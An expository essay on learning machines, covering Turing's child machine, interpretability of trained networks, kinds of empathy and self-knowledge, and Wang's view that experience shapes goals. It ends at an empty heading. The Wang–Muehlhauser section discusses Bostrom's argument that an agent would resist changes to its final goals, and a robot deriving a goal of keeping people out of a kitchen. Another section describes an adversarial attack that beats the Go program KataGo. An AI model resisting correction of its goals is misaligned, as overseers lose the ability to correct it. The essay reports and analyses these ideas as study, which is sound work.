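# Must a Learning Machine Understand Others, and Can It Fully Know Itself?

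## The two questions and the terms they use

A learning machine is a system whose behaviour comes largely from training or experience rather than from rules written in advance. The language models behind present-day chatbots, for example, gained the ability to translate a letter or console a caller by training on enormous amounts of text. Some people infer that a machine that learns must come to understand other minds, and perhaps even to feel with them. They also infer that nobody, including its builders and the machine itself, can fully know how it works. Both claims use ordinary words ("must", "understand", "fully", "know") that each have several meanings, and an argument that supports a claim under one meaning may not support it under another.

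### Turing's child machine

The idea is nearly as old as the electronic computer. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Turing (1950) asked whether a digital computer could answer typed questions so well that a questioner could not tell it from a person. He guessed that it would need storage for about a thousand million binary digits. At his own rate of a thousand digits a day, sixty people would need fifty years to fill that store by hand, even if they discarded none of their work, so he wanted a faster method.

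Turing suggested programming a child's mind instead of an adult's, and then educating it. An adult mind is the product of its state at birth, its education, and its other experience. Turing compared the child's brain to a new notebook with mostly blank sheets. He hoped it contains so little mechanism at birth that a programmer could reproduce it, and that teaching could supply the rest. The first attempt would probably be poor. The experimenter would teach the machine, see how well it learned, alter the design and try again. This process resembles evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection.

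Part of the teaching would use rewards and punishments. A punishment signal makes whatever happened just before it less likely to happen again, and a reward signal makes it more likely. Turing noted that these definitions do not presuppose any feelings in the machine. He added that if the teacher has no other channel, the pupil can receive no more information than there are signals. A child who had to learn a long poem by guessing words and taking a blow for each wrong guess would end up very sore. So the teacher also needs "unemotional" channels, such as a symbolic language for giving orders. In a 1948 report, which Sterrett examines in *Turing and the Integration of Human and Machine Intelligence*, Turing had already remarked that a human being isolated from others develops no intellectual power. He built one small child machine and taught it a few things, but did not count the experiment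 a success.

The idea of a learning machine is puzzling because a machine's rules are supposed to describe completely how it will react, whatever its history. Such rules already cover every change that experience could bring about, so they never change, and it is unclear how the machine can learn. Turing accepted that these rules are fixed, but answered that learning alters other rules of a less pretentious kind, "claiming only an ephemeral validity". He invited a comparison with the Constitution of the United States, presumably because statutes change while the procedure for making them stays the same. In a simple learning machine, the permanent rule might be "after a punishment signal, make the last action less likely", and a learned rule might be "when the bell rings, turn left". Later punishments can erase the rule about the bell without changing the permanent rule.

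Someone who programs an ordinary computation tries to keep a clear mental picture of the machine's state at each moment. Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but can still predict to some extent what the pupil will do. Knowing how a machine works is different from knowing how it will behave, and a person can have a fair amount of one kind of knowledge with very little of the other.

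### Training, weights and activations

Turing also sketched networks of simple units with random connections, which Proudfoot (2017) describes as the first example of computing by means of neural networks. Most of today's learning machines are neural networks, though far larger ones. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the result on, usually after a simple step such as replacing negative results with zero. Training sets the weights. Activations are the numbers that the units compute for a particular input.

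A toy case shows the difference. A single unit has two inputs, with weights 2 and −1. If we leave out the further step, inputs of 0.5 and 0.8 give an activation of 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.2. If the right answer is 1, the output is 0.8 too low. The training program calculates how much a small change in each weight would shift the output, then moves each weight a little in the direction that shrinks the error. A weight on a larger input affects the output more, so it gets a larger correction. With a step size of one half, the weights become 2.2 and −0.68, and the same inputs now give 0.556, which is closer to 1. In a real network, this method, called gradient descent, corrects all the weights together, on one batch of examples after another. In the New Statesman's (2019) example, the adjusting continues until pictures of cats reliably produce the output "cat" and other pictures "not cat".

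A language model is first trained to predict text, so the right answer at each point is whatever came next in the document. Developers usually then train it further on instructions and tasks, which is called post-training. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on that year's International AI Safety Report, improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training. In ordinary use, the weights stay fixed and only the activations change from one input to the next.

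Turing's answer to his puzzle fits this procedure well. The arithmetic of the units and the recipe for correcting weights stay fixed, while the weights hold what the system has learned so far. The weights can also change quickly. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, trained a small network to sort satellite photographs into six kinds of land cover, such as water, road and trees. Between the third and the fourth correction of the weights, its accuracy rose from 35.6% to 76.6%, without anyone having written a rule for recognising water.

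### Why having every number is not having an explanation

The builders of a neural network can read every weight after training and compute every activation for any input. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that the builders may still not know how the network works. Fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students come to understand those lines. But the trained network has millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording knew of nobody who felt they understood how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

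Lillicrap and Kording think we lack a short description of what trained networks learn. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 games, yet three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable, and someone who has those rules understands the game. Nobody knows a comparable list for Go. Any handful of Go rules leaves out a great deal that a strong player uses, and the weights of a network that plays Go well must somehow contain that complexity. Much of what a network learns about everyday objects also consists of particular facts that can't be derived from a principle, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns tend to hold them. Lillicrap and Kording leave open that someone may one day find an intermediate language for describing trained networks. Readers could dispute their standard, though, since it makes brevity a condition of understanding, and perhaps some minds could understand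 a long description.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, locate the gap using three levels of analysis that the vision theorist David Marr distinguished in 1982: what a computation is for, what procedure and representations it uses, and how a physical device carries it out. For a neural network, researchers know essentially everything formal about the third level, which is multiplication by weights, but they mostly don't know the procedure. Finding a procedure that gives the same outputs is not enough, because the network may use a different one. Suppose two pupils add the whole numbers from 1 to 100. One adds them in order, the other multiplies 50 by 101, and both get 5,050. A description of the shortcut would predict the first pupil's answer perfectly but misdescribe how that pupil reached it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi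 therefore require an explanation to match the network's intermediate activations as well as its outputs.

Ahmed's main experiment is a recent example. He gave Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, every weight of several small image classifiers as plain text, about 125,000 numbers each, with no way to run them. The model did local arithmetic well. From one network's stored statistics, it correctly worked out that training had stopped after about three corrections. But it mistook a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for one trained on animal photographs. When Ahmed rearranged the outputs of a network trained on a well-known image collection, the model still found which outputs belonged together but gave them the wrong class names, apparently because it relied on the collection's usual order.

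These were mostly single runs, with one model. Ahmed also reports a contrary claim by Takehi and colleagues that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can name the game a small network was trained to play by reading its weights, though the prompt in that test labelled the network's inputs. His own results do not refute theirs, but they do show a case where a reader had every number and was mistaken about what the numbers were for.

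Transparency is the degree to which people can learn how a system produces its behaviour. Interpretability is research into explaining a trained network from its weights and activations.

### Understanding, empathy and concern

The claim that learning machines must understand others treats several capacities as one, though a person can have some of them without the others. For example, three people might visit a man in hospital who is badly frightened the evening before his operation.

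A swindler notices the man's fear at once. He also works out that the man wrongly believes the hospital may postpone the operation if a payment is late, and he sells him a worthless guarantee. The swindler's trade depends on his skill at social understanding, the ability to work out what others believe, want, feel and expect. Psychologists call the core of this ability "theory of mind". His trade also depends on his skill at cognitive empathy, the narrower ability to know what another person feels.

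Affective empathy is having a feeling because someone else has it. For example, a woman sits down by the bed of an old friend who is afraid, and within a minute her own stomach is tight. Her empathy may not help him, because she may find the fear so hard to bear that she makes an excuse and goes home.

The nurse has seen many such evenings and feels no fear. She stays after her shift to explain the anaesthetic because she wants him to have a better night. From here on, concern means being motivated by another's welfare for its own sake. If the nurse had stayed only because a supervisor was watching, she would not have been acting out of concern, even if she had used the same words.

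The same kind words can come from any of the three visitors, so behaviour is an awkward guide to what lies behind it. Affective empathy raises a further difficulty for machines because its definition mentions a feeling. Turing quoted a Professor Jefferson, who had insisted in 1949 that no mechanism could feel, and "not merely artificially signal", grief or pleasure. Turing replied that if one must be a machine to credit it with thought, then by the same standard one cannot credit other people with thought either. His reply concerns thinking and does not provide a way to find out whether a machine has a feeling or only produces the signs of one.

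### Three ways of knowing oneself

Self-knowledge can similarly mean different things. Suppose someone interrupts a chess program mid-game and asks about its next move.

The program may store a complete, correct copy of its own code and weights, which is self-description. It could print the entire copy in reply, but the questioner would not know the move until somebody ran the copy.

Self-prediction is the program's ability to output its next move in advance. The program can do this without any insight by running its move-choosing routine early and printing the result. It is harder to predict how it would play if an engineer changed the value it assigns to bishops. Turing had something like this in mind when he wrote that a machine can be its own subject matter and might predict the effect of alterations in its own structure.

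Self-explanation is a system's ability to say correctly which of its internal processes produced its behaviour. Suppose a chess program moves a knight because a stored table of openings lists that move, then prints that the knight will help to control the centre. The knight will do so, but that is not why the program made the move. A program could correctly predict all its moves and still give a false explanation of every one.

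An explanation can be true without coming from the state it describes. The manufacturer could have stored the sentence "opening moves come from a table", and the program would still print it after an engineer deleted the table. Introspection, in the sense that researchers on language models need, requires the report to depend causally on the internal state it reports, so that deleting the table would change the report. A system has privileged access when it has information about its own state that an outside observer of its inputs and outputs lacks. Someone who had timed the program's replies over a thousand games might well have guessed that there was a table, so an honest report about the table, even an introspective one, would give that observer no new information.

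### What "must" and "full" can mean

In the first question, whether a learning machine must understand others, "must" can mean "is logically required to." A learning machine without social understanding would then be a contradiction, like a triangle with four sides. A coherent description of such a machine would be enough to refute the claim, even if no such machine existed.

A more modest reading is that simple learners may do without social understanding, but no learner can exceed a certain level of ability without it. Anyone who defends this has to specify the kind of ability, since negotiating a ceasefire and proving theorems may well require different things. They also have to show that a learner could not reach the same performance in some other way.

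An even weaker claim is that social understanding is likely under present training, because developers start from human writing and then train for helpful answers. Experiments on current systems bear directly on this reading but much less on the others, because even a hundred language models with excellent social understanding would not rule out an equally able machine that was trained differently and lacked it. Each reading also needs to be considered separately for social understanding, for each kind of empathy and for concern, since the example of the swindler shows that an argument for one may not hold for the rest.

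The second question is whether anyone, the machine included, can fully know how it works. "Full" may mean complete, covering everything relevant to the behaviour on every possible input. Even this is ambiguous, because a list of all the weights is complete in one sense but, for the reasons above, may explain very little. "Full" may also mean sufficient for a purpose. Lillicrap and Kording grant that a simplified model of how the brain moves the eyes might predict eye movements well enough for some practical use. Similarly, someone can test whether Ahmed's satellite network usually confuses roads with buildings by using a few hundred photographs of roads, but would need far more to guarantee that it never will.

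What suffices also depends on what the observer is allowed to examine. Turing defied anyone to predict the behavior of a small program he had written from its replies alone, but anyone who had the program could run it. "Cannot", like "must", is ambiguous. It may mean that something is logically impossible or only that present methods can't do it.

The same is true of the machine's knowledge of itself. A chess program that can estimate how long its next move will take has enough self-knowledge to manage its clock, even if it has no account of how it judges a position.

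## In what sense learning systems are heuristic and shaped by their surroundings

A chess program with a clock must eventually stop searching and play the best move it has found. Pei Wang, an AI researcher at Temple University, thinks all intelligence works under this kind of pressure. He concludes that designers cannot decide in advance how a learning machine will behave, because much of its behavior will depend on its surroundings. These include everything outside the machine that shapes what it learns, such as data, tasks, rewards and other agents.

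### Wang's argument

Wang, Li and Hammer (2018), in *Self in NARS, an AGI System*, define intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system has fixed memory and processing speed. Problems can arrive at any moment, and a late answer may be worth less than a prompt one. The system also has to accept problems of any content, including ones its designer never thought of.

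A system in this position can't consider every possibility, so it considers the few that it judges from experience to be important and relevant, and gives the best answer it can find at the moment. With more time or knowledge, it might have done better. Its procedure is therefore heuristic, meaning that it usually works in the conditions where it developed but isn't guaranteed to give the right answer.

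Wang then argues that experience shapes both a system's beliefs and its goals. A designer can give the system its first goals, but the system uses its beliefs to derive further goals from them. For example, a household robot with the goal of keeping the kitchen clean may notice that the kitchen stays clean when nobody cooks, and derive the goal of keeping people out. The new goal depends on what the robot happened to observe, so it doesn't follow logically from the first goal alone, and a robot in another house might have derived a different one.

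If conduct depends on derived goals, and derived goals depend on experience, a designer who does not control the experience does not fully control the conduct. Wang drew this conclusion in *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser, 2012), an exchange of letters. He wrote that a friendly machine would be "mainly the result of proper education, not proper design", and compared this to how parents cannot be required to have only babies who will never become criminals. Wang's *A General Theory of Intelligence* treats education as a special form of socialization, in which a society has some control over the learner's experience.

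This part of the argument depends heavily on Wang's definition of intelligence, which one may reject. Muehlhauser, who then directed the Singularity Institute, a research group on AI safety, defined intelligence as the capacity to use resources efficiently to achieve goals, whether or not the system adapts as Wang requires. Wang's definition also fits today's language models awkwardly. He calls a system "instinctive" if its major components stay unchanged after the system is formed, and a language model's weights stay fixed in ordinary use. But the rest of the argument depends only on the weaker premise that a machine is finite, learns from experience, and faces problems that nobody has listed in advance. Many real systems meet that description during training, however one defines intelligence.

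### Two robots and some dogs

Wang's own program, NARS, bases its beliefs on experience. It reasons with sentences in a formal language, not with a neural network, and attaches two numbers to each belief. If w is the total amount of evidence and w⁺ the favourable part, the frequency is f = w⁺/w and the confidence is c = w/(w + k). The constant k, which is 1 by default, determines how quickly confidence grows as evidence accumulates.

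Suppose two identical robots run NARS, one in a village and one in a town, and each has met five dogs. Four of the village dogs were friendly, but only one of the town dogs was. For the belief "dogs are friendly", the village robot has f = 4/5 = 0.8 and the town robot has f = 1/5 = 0.2. For both, confidence is c = 5/6, or about 0.83. The robots have opposite expectations but hold them with equal confidence, because confidence depends only on the amount of evidence.

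If the robots share what they know, NARS pools their evidence into ten dogs, five of them friendly, so f = 0.5 and c = 10/11, or about 0.91. If the two bodies of evidence overlap, pooling would count some dogs twice, so NARS chooses one of the two judgments instead. The pooled belief has more confidence than either original, but it may be less useful to both robots. If village dogs really are friendlier than town dogs, 0.5 is too low for the village and too high for the town.

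Further experience can shrink the difference, provided the robots keep meeting dogs. If both robots move to a city and meet the same 90 dogs, half of them friendly, the village robot ends at 49/95, about 0.52, and the town robot at 46/95, about 0.48. But if the town robot avoids dogs because its estimate is low, it collects no new evidence and stays at 0.2. Early experience can therefore have a lasting effect by keeping the system from the experience that would correct it.

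A system's design also affects what it concludes. With k = 5 instead of 1, five dogs would give a confidence of only 0.5, so a differently built robot could draw a more cautious conclusion from the same dogs. Wang accepts this, and wrote to Muehlhauser that both nature and nurture determine an intelligent system's behaviour. He claims that the same design can lead to very different goals.

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, made a related point with an ant on a beach. The ant may follow a very simple rule, but its path winds around the ripples and pebbles in its way, so an observer who saw only the path might think the ant had an elaborate plan. The example shows how complex surroundings can produce complex behaviour, but it leaves out learning. If the ant follows a fixed rule, its path straightens as soon as it reaches smooth sand. The town robot, however,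 still expects the dogs to be unfriendly on its first day in the village. Predicting what a learning machine will do may therefore require knowing its history as well as its design and present surroundings.

### Whether the final goals change too

Muehlhauser agreed that an advanced system's instrumental goals, which it pursues as means to something else, will change with experience, but he denied that its final goals, which it pursues for their own sake, will change too. He relied on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future, so it has a reason now to prevent them from being changed. The robot might give up keeping people out of the kitchen once it finds a better method, but by this argument it would resist any change that made it stop caring about a clean kitchen.

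Muehlhauser also thought that people can use a system's final goals to make predictions about it. He granted that nobody can predict its exact behaviour from its goals, because that also depends on its knowledge and resources. But the more it has of both, the more confident an observer can be that it will succeed. If a superintelligent machine's only final goal were to play through the video game Super Mario Bros within 30 minutes, an observer who did not know how it worked could still be fairly sure that it would do so. Turing noticed the same separation between mechanism and behaviour in his pupil machine. People rely on it when they expect to lose to a chess master but cannot predict the master's moves.

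Wang had already given most of his answer in letters of 10 and 12 April, before Muehlhauser's replies about final goals and prediction on 19 April. The next day Wang wrote that both had made their beliefs clear, and he ended the exchange. In his earlier letters he had argued that it is wrong to assume a system's initial goals will always dominate its decisions, and that even if they did, the system could cause damage out of ignorance in an unfamiliar situation. Engineers might guarantee safety by fixing the goals, knowledge and resources all at once, but Wang thought the result would be an ordinary computer and not an intelligent one.

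Bostrom's argument shows that an agent has a reason to protect its final goals, but not that it will succeed. The agent would have to notice the threat and have the means to prevent it, and a system with insufficient resources may lack both. NARS assigns priorities to its tasks and removes those whose priority falls too low, so the system might lose an original goal without ever deciding to abandon it. But this is a feature of one design, and an engineer could exempt the original goals from removal, so Wang's argument shows only that a learning system's final goals may drift.

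Wang's point about ignorance is harder to answer, because Muehlhauser's predictions improve as a system gains knowledge and resources, and Wang is concerned with systems that have too little of both. Even a reliable prediction of the result doesn't determine how the system will reach it. For example, an observer of the Super Mario machine knows that it will finish the game in time, but not what else it will do to make sure of that. Muehlhauser did not dispute this, and he expected unintended consequences for humanity because nobody knows how to tell such a machine to do what people want.

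### Adding with a bag of heuristics

Wang told Muehlhauser that only theorems can be proved correct, and that conclusions about the world can't. Whether the next dog is friendly is a question about the world, but addition has methods that always work. If learning could produce only heuristics, a network that learned to add would have to do so without using one of those methods.

The learning procedure itself is a heuristic. *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models* (2026) notes that researchers currently believe no method can learn from every source of data, so they have compared many methods on shared datasets to see which work best. But a fallible procedure can still produce an infallible result, as when a mathematician's hunch leads to a valid proof.

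Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four language models solve short arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =". They ran a model on this problem but replaced one component's activation with its value from a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =". If the answer 158 became less likely, that component mattered. The components they found this way accounted for 96% of Llama3-8B's performance on such problems. In that model's middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough.

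Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the problem. One is active in subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Combining such crude rules can give an exact answer. For example, if one rule raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another those from 140 to 165, and a third those ending in 8, only 158 gets a higher score from all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and they place it between a general algorithm and memorizing individual answers.

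They tested the idea by switching neurons off. Removing all the neurons of one heuristic type lowered accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern by 29 points on average, from about 95%, and by less on other problems. When they removed the neurons for the heuristics that applied to a particular problem, accuracy fell much further. In Pythia-6.9B, whose makers published copies from different stages of its training, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage examined.

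The problems the model got wrong had more applicable heuristics than the ones it got right, but those heuristics gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. So the model erred because its relevant rules together gave too little support, not because it had none. One wouldn't expect column addition to fail this way. Nikankin and colleagues note that they defined the types of heuristic themselves, and that they studied models that read a number like 226 as a single symbol. A model that reads separate digits might use another method.

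### Adding by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that a small network had learned something much closer to an algorithm. The task was addition modulo 113, where 0 follows 112, as on a clock with 113 hours. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. At first it only memorized the training pairs. After around 10,000 passes through them, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call "grokking".

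The network treats each number as an angle. To add a and b, it has to find the angle reached by turning through one and then the other, and the standard identities give the position of that angle:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

Here x = wa and y = wb, where w is the angle for one unit. The network then gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).

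A cosine is largest, at 1, when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns. The correct answer always gets that score.

For example, on a clock, five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 becomes 270 degrees, with cosine 0 and sine −1, and 5 becomes 150 degrees, with cosine −0.866 and sine 0.5. The identities give a cosine of 0 × (−0.866) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5 and a sine of (−1) × (−0.866) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.866. These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The answer 2 scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.866 × 0.866 = 1, the neighbouring answers 1 and 3 score 0.866, and the opposite answer, 8, scores −1.

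On a clock with 113 hours, the neighbours of the right answer would score about 0.998, close enough to 1 to risk confusion. As *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, the network avoids this problem by using several circles at once, each turning at a different speed. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed uses five, on which one unit is 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 or 52/113 of a full turn. On the first circle alone, an answer wrong by 8 still scores 0.998. If we add the five scores with equal weight, the right answer gets 5 and the answer wrong by 8 gets only about 1.4.

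Nanda and colleagues checked that the network depends on these circles. Removing any one of the five from the output made the errors much larger, while removing everything except the five reduced the error by 70%. The network's arithmetic is still slightly off, since in one place it multiplies two terms by 44.6 and 43.6 where the identity needs equal numbers. This doesn't stop it from answering correctly, because the right answer only has to get the highest score.

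So training can produce a method that is valid for every input, and the claim that everything learned is heuristic is false if it means that a learned procedure can never be a correct algorithm. Wang's distinction is still useful, because the trigonometric identity is a theorem, but researchers needed experiments to show that this network follows it. They could also test all 12,769 pairs here, but nobody can test every input to a language model.

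### What language models do with the circles

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found such a method in models trained on general text, whereas the small network had only one task. They studied how three language models, two of which Nikankin and colleagues had also examined, add numbers from 0 to 99. The models represent a number by its position on a line and on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The circle with period 10, for example, encodes the last digit. A line combined with a circle makes a helix. Replacing the activations for a number with values calculated from a fitted helix preserved most of the information that the model needed for the sum.

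Their account has gaps. They could not isolate the step that turns the helices of the two numbers into the helix of the sum, although they suspect that the models use identities like those above. The evidence was weaker for Llama3.1-8B than for the other two models, and they accept that rotation may be only one of several methods the models use. GPT-J, the model they studied most closely, got only 80.5% of these simple sums right, so a model can have the outline of a general method and still carry it out badly.

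*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides researchers into an algorithm camp and a heuristics camp, but the two may be closer than that suggests. A neuron that responds to results ending in 8 looks like a heuristic on its own, but it could be responding to a position on the circle with period 10. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use such circular features and regard them as part of a more complex mechanism.

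It may be more useful to ask how widely a model applies the same mechanism. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examined how Llama-3.1-8B calculates with hours, days and months. To find the month six months after September, the model uses its ordinary decimal addition to get 9 + 6 = 15 and then converts 15 to March, rather than using a special procedure for a cycle of twelve. The paper identified 28 neurons that help with this addition. The experiments covered one model and three kinds of cycle, so other models may work differently.

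*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that a general mechanism of this sort gives people a reason to trust the model on sums it has never seen, as long as the mechanism continues to activate and control the output. A correct method for adding doesn't help if the model fails to treat a problem as addition.

### When training yields a general method

The same kind of neural network can learn an algorithm or a heuristic depending on its training examples. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a task in which the model has to say whether a path joins each pair of points in a graph, which is a set of points with lines between some of them. Ye and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, on random graphs with 20 points. It was almost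 perfect on new random graphs, but it got nearly every graph wrong when the graphs were made of two separate chains of ten points each.

The task has an exact solution. Each layer can triple the distance over which the model follows lines, so L layers reach 3ᴸ steps. A shortcut is to answer "connected" if both points have many lines. This is usually right on random graphs, but it fails when the points are in two unconnected clusters that each have many lines.

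The longest path in a chain of ten points has nine steps, so the two-layer model could have solved the chains. Ye and colleagues trace its failure to the training examples. Some random graphs contain paths of more than nine steps, which the exact method cannot follow with two layers. On those graphs, only the shortcut reduces the error, so training strengthens it. When every path has nine steps or fewer, the shortcut mainly produces false connections between separate parts of a graph, so training weakens it. When Ye and colleagues trained the same kind of model without the graphs that had longer paths, it succeeded on the chains.

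Training worked best on graphs with paths up to the longest the model could handle, although a small share of longer paths did little harm. Easier examples were sometimes worse. A one-layer model has the capacity to handle paths of three steps, but it failed on them when trained only on graphs with paths of at most two.

These results support part of Wang's argument and limit another part. The model relied on a heuristic when the problems exceeded its resources, as he would expect. When the resources were sufficient, the same design could learn the exact method, and what it learned depended on its examples, much as it did for the two robots. The proofs cover a simplified transformer with some restrictions on its weights. The experiments with standard transformers are consistent with the proofs, but they tested only this one task.

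The amount of data also affects which rule a network learns. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) propose in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* that a network behaves as if it were minimizing the total number of bits needed to describe a rule and the data the rule leaves unexplained. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits unexplained per example, while a better rule takes 1,000 bits and leaves 0.1. The better rule takes 900 more bits to describe but saves 0.4 per example, so its total is smaller only after 2,250 examples. Below that number, the theory predicts that the network will use the shortcut. More data does not always help, because it can also lead the network to learn a complex pattern that happens to be unreliable.

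Training settings also matter. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, helped the network of Nanda and colleagues learn its circles. A weight stays large only if the corrections that reduce the error keep pushing it back up. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the network only memorized. On language, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) reports that changing the training objective, but not the data, led models to learn a rule based on the hierarchical structure of sentences. It argues that today's language models do not rely purely on shallow heuristics, although earlier ones often did. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) is less optimistic about learned systems in general. For example, image classifiers often rely on an object's texture where people rely on its shape, and larger networks have not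 solved the problem of shortcuts.

### A blind spot in Go

The board game Go provides an example of a heuristic that fails outside its training conditions. The program KataGo plays better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes another program that researchers trained specifically to beat it. The attacking program sets up a position in which some stones form a ring, a shape that KataGo handles badly, and then captures a large group. One of the researchers, a skilled Go player, learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help and convincingly beat several superhuman programs.

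KataGo lost even when it could examine up to ten million positions for each move, presumably because its search depends on a learned judgment of the positions it reaches, and that judgment is wrong about the rings. Its strong play against ordinary opponents had not revealed this weakness because those games hardly ever produced the positions that would have exposed it.

KataGo's developer then added examples of the attack to its training, which only partly helped. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new version of the attack won 65% of its games against the program of December 2023. After the developer added more positions in February 2024, another version, which used a larger and more oblong ring, still won 56% of its games against the program of May 2024, even though KataGo was searching much more deeply. The win rate was lower than against the original program,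 so the retraining had probably narrowed the range of attacks that worked. But the program had evidently not learned the general fact about rings that human players grasp easily, and it had to be trained on each new kind of ring separately.

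## Whether intelligence needs other people and a shared language

KataGo learned Go mostly by playing against itself, so before the attacks it had rarely played an opponent that built rings. A human beginner learns from teachers, books and rivals whose habits differ from their own. Many writers have concluded that a mind can't develop far without other people. If they are right, a learning machine must in some sense be social, though it might not understand the people it learned from.

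People who call intelligence social may mean that a learner acquires it from others, as an apprentice learns a trade, that it evolved for dealing with others, or that it exists only within a community, as money does. Only the third meaning implies that a person stranded alone on an island would not be intelligent, just as their banknotes would have no value there.

Intelligence can need other people to evolve or develop without needing them afterward. A hermit who went to school for twenty years acquired much of his intelligence from others but now lives without them. Similarly, an ability that evolved for managing rivals may be useful for solving crossword puzzles.

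### Acquiring intelligence from others

Turing wrote in 1948 that an isolated man develops no intellectual power. This was a claim about how people acquire that power. He thought a person has to spend about the first twenty years of life absorbing other people's techniques, and may then do a little research and make a few discoveries to pass on. He therefore regarded the search for new techniques as the work of the whole human community, and called it the cultural search. He offered no experiment to support this account.

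The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky had described how such learning might work. He held that each of a child's higher mental abilities appears first between people and only later within the child. For example, a baby reaches for a toy that is too far away, and his mother brings it. After many repetitions, the baby stretches out his hand for her to see, and the failed grasp has become pointing. Similarly, small children talk to themselves aloud when a task is hard, and Vygotsky believed that this speech gradually becomes silent thinking in words. In his view, other people supply part of the child's way of thinking as well as facts to think about.

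The American psychologist Michael Tomasello emphasizes joint attention, in which a child and an adult look at the same thing and each knows the other is looking too. In 2007, he, Esther Herrmann and several colleagues gave the same tests to about a hundred children aged two and a half, a similar number of chimpanzees, and 32 orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause. The children did much better at learning from a demonstration, communicating, and working out what someone was trying to do. Tomasello thinks this early advantage lets people learn what earlier generations discovered and add to it.

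The testers were human, which may have put the apes at a disadvantage on the social tasks. But the apes matched the children on the physical problems without much of the joint attention that Tomasello considers distinctive of human beings, which counts against a strong version of the acquisition claim. Chimpanzees live in groups, so the results don't show what an ape could learn alone.

Wang defends a weaker view than Turing's. He writes that living in a society is not a precondition for intelligence, but that a system will be "highly restricted" if all its knowledge comes from its own sensors and movements. He still calls socialization necessary, because a system needs social knowledge to cooperate with others effectively. It has to know what they generally believe, want and do to predict what will happen when it tells them something. Wang also doesn't consider a natural language such as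 English necessary for intelligence.

His robots show how large the restriction can be. A robot that has met five dogs has a confidence of 5/6, or about 0.83, in its belief about whether dogs are friendly. If a hundred such robots have met different dogs and pool their evidence, each gets a confidence of 500/501, or about 0.998. A robot learning alone from one new dog a day would need 500 days to reach the same confidence. Other robots save time in this example, but for events before it existed, a robot may have no source except other people's reports.

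Wang notes that two copies of NARS can exchange sentences in their own formal language and still misunderstand each other, because the meaning of a term depends on each copy's experience. The village robot might report a dog at the gate as good news, and the town robot would take the report as a warning. When society's common knowledge conflicts with a system's own experience, Wang's system weighs the two together. It may keep its own opinion if the evidence is strong, but it then communicates and cooperates less well with others.

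### Intelligence for dealing with others

The British psychologist Nicholas Humphrey proposed in 1976 that primates owe much of their intelligence to the difficulty of living together. He had watched wild gorillas, whose food was plentiful and easy to get, and came to think they needed their intelligence to deal with other gorillas. An animal in a group has to predict companions who are also predicting it, so each move changes the problem, as in chess.

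The anthropologist Robin Dunbar looked for evidence of this pressure in the brain. In 1992, he reported that primate species with a larger neocortex relative to the rest of the brain tend to live in larger groups. He extended the trend to humans and estimated a group size of about 150.

Later work has weakened the case. Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species in 2017 and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did. Fruit eaters, which have to remember where and when fruit ripens, tended to have larger brains than leaf eaters. In 2021, Patrik Lindenfors and colleagues repeated the calculation behind Dunbar's 150 with newer data and methods, and found a range of uncertainty so wide that they thought no particular number was justified.

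Even if Humphrey and Dunbar's social-brain hypothesis explains how primates became intelligent, it does not follow that every intelligent thing must be social. The origin of an ability does not settle what it requires or what it can do. Feathers, for example, may have kept dinosaurs warm long before any of them flew. There may be other routes to intelligence, and a learning machine has no ancestors that competed for rank in a troop.

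### Intelligence within a community

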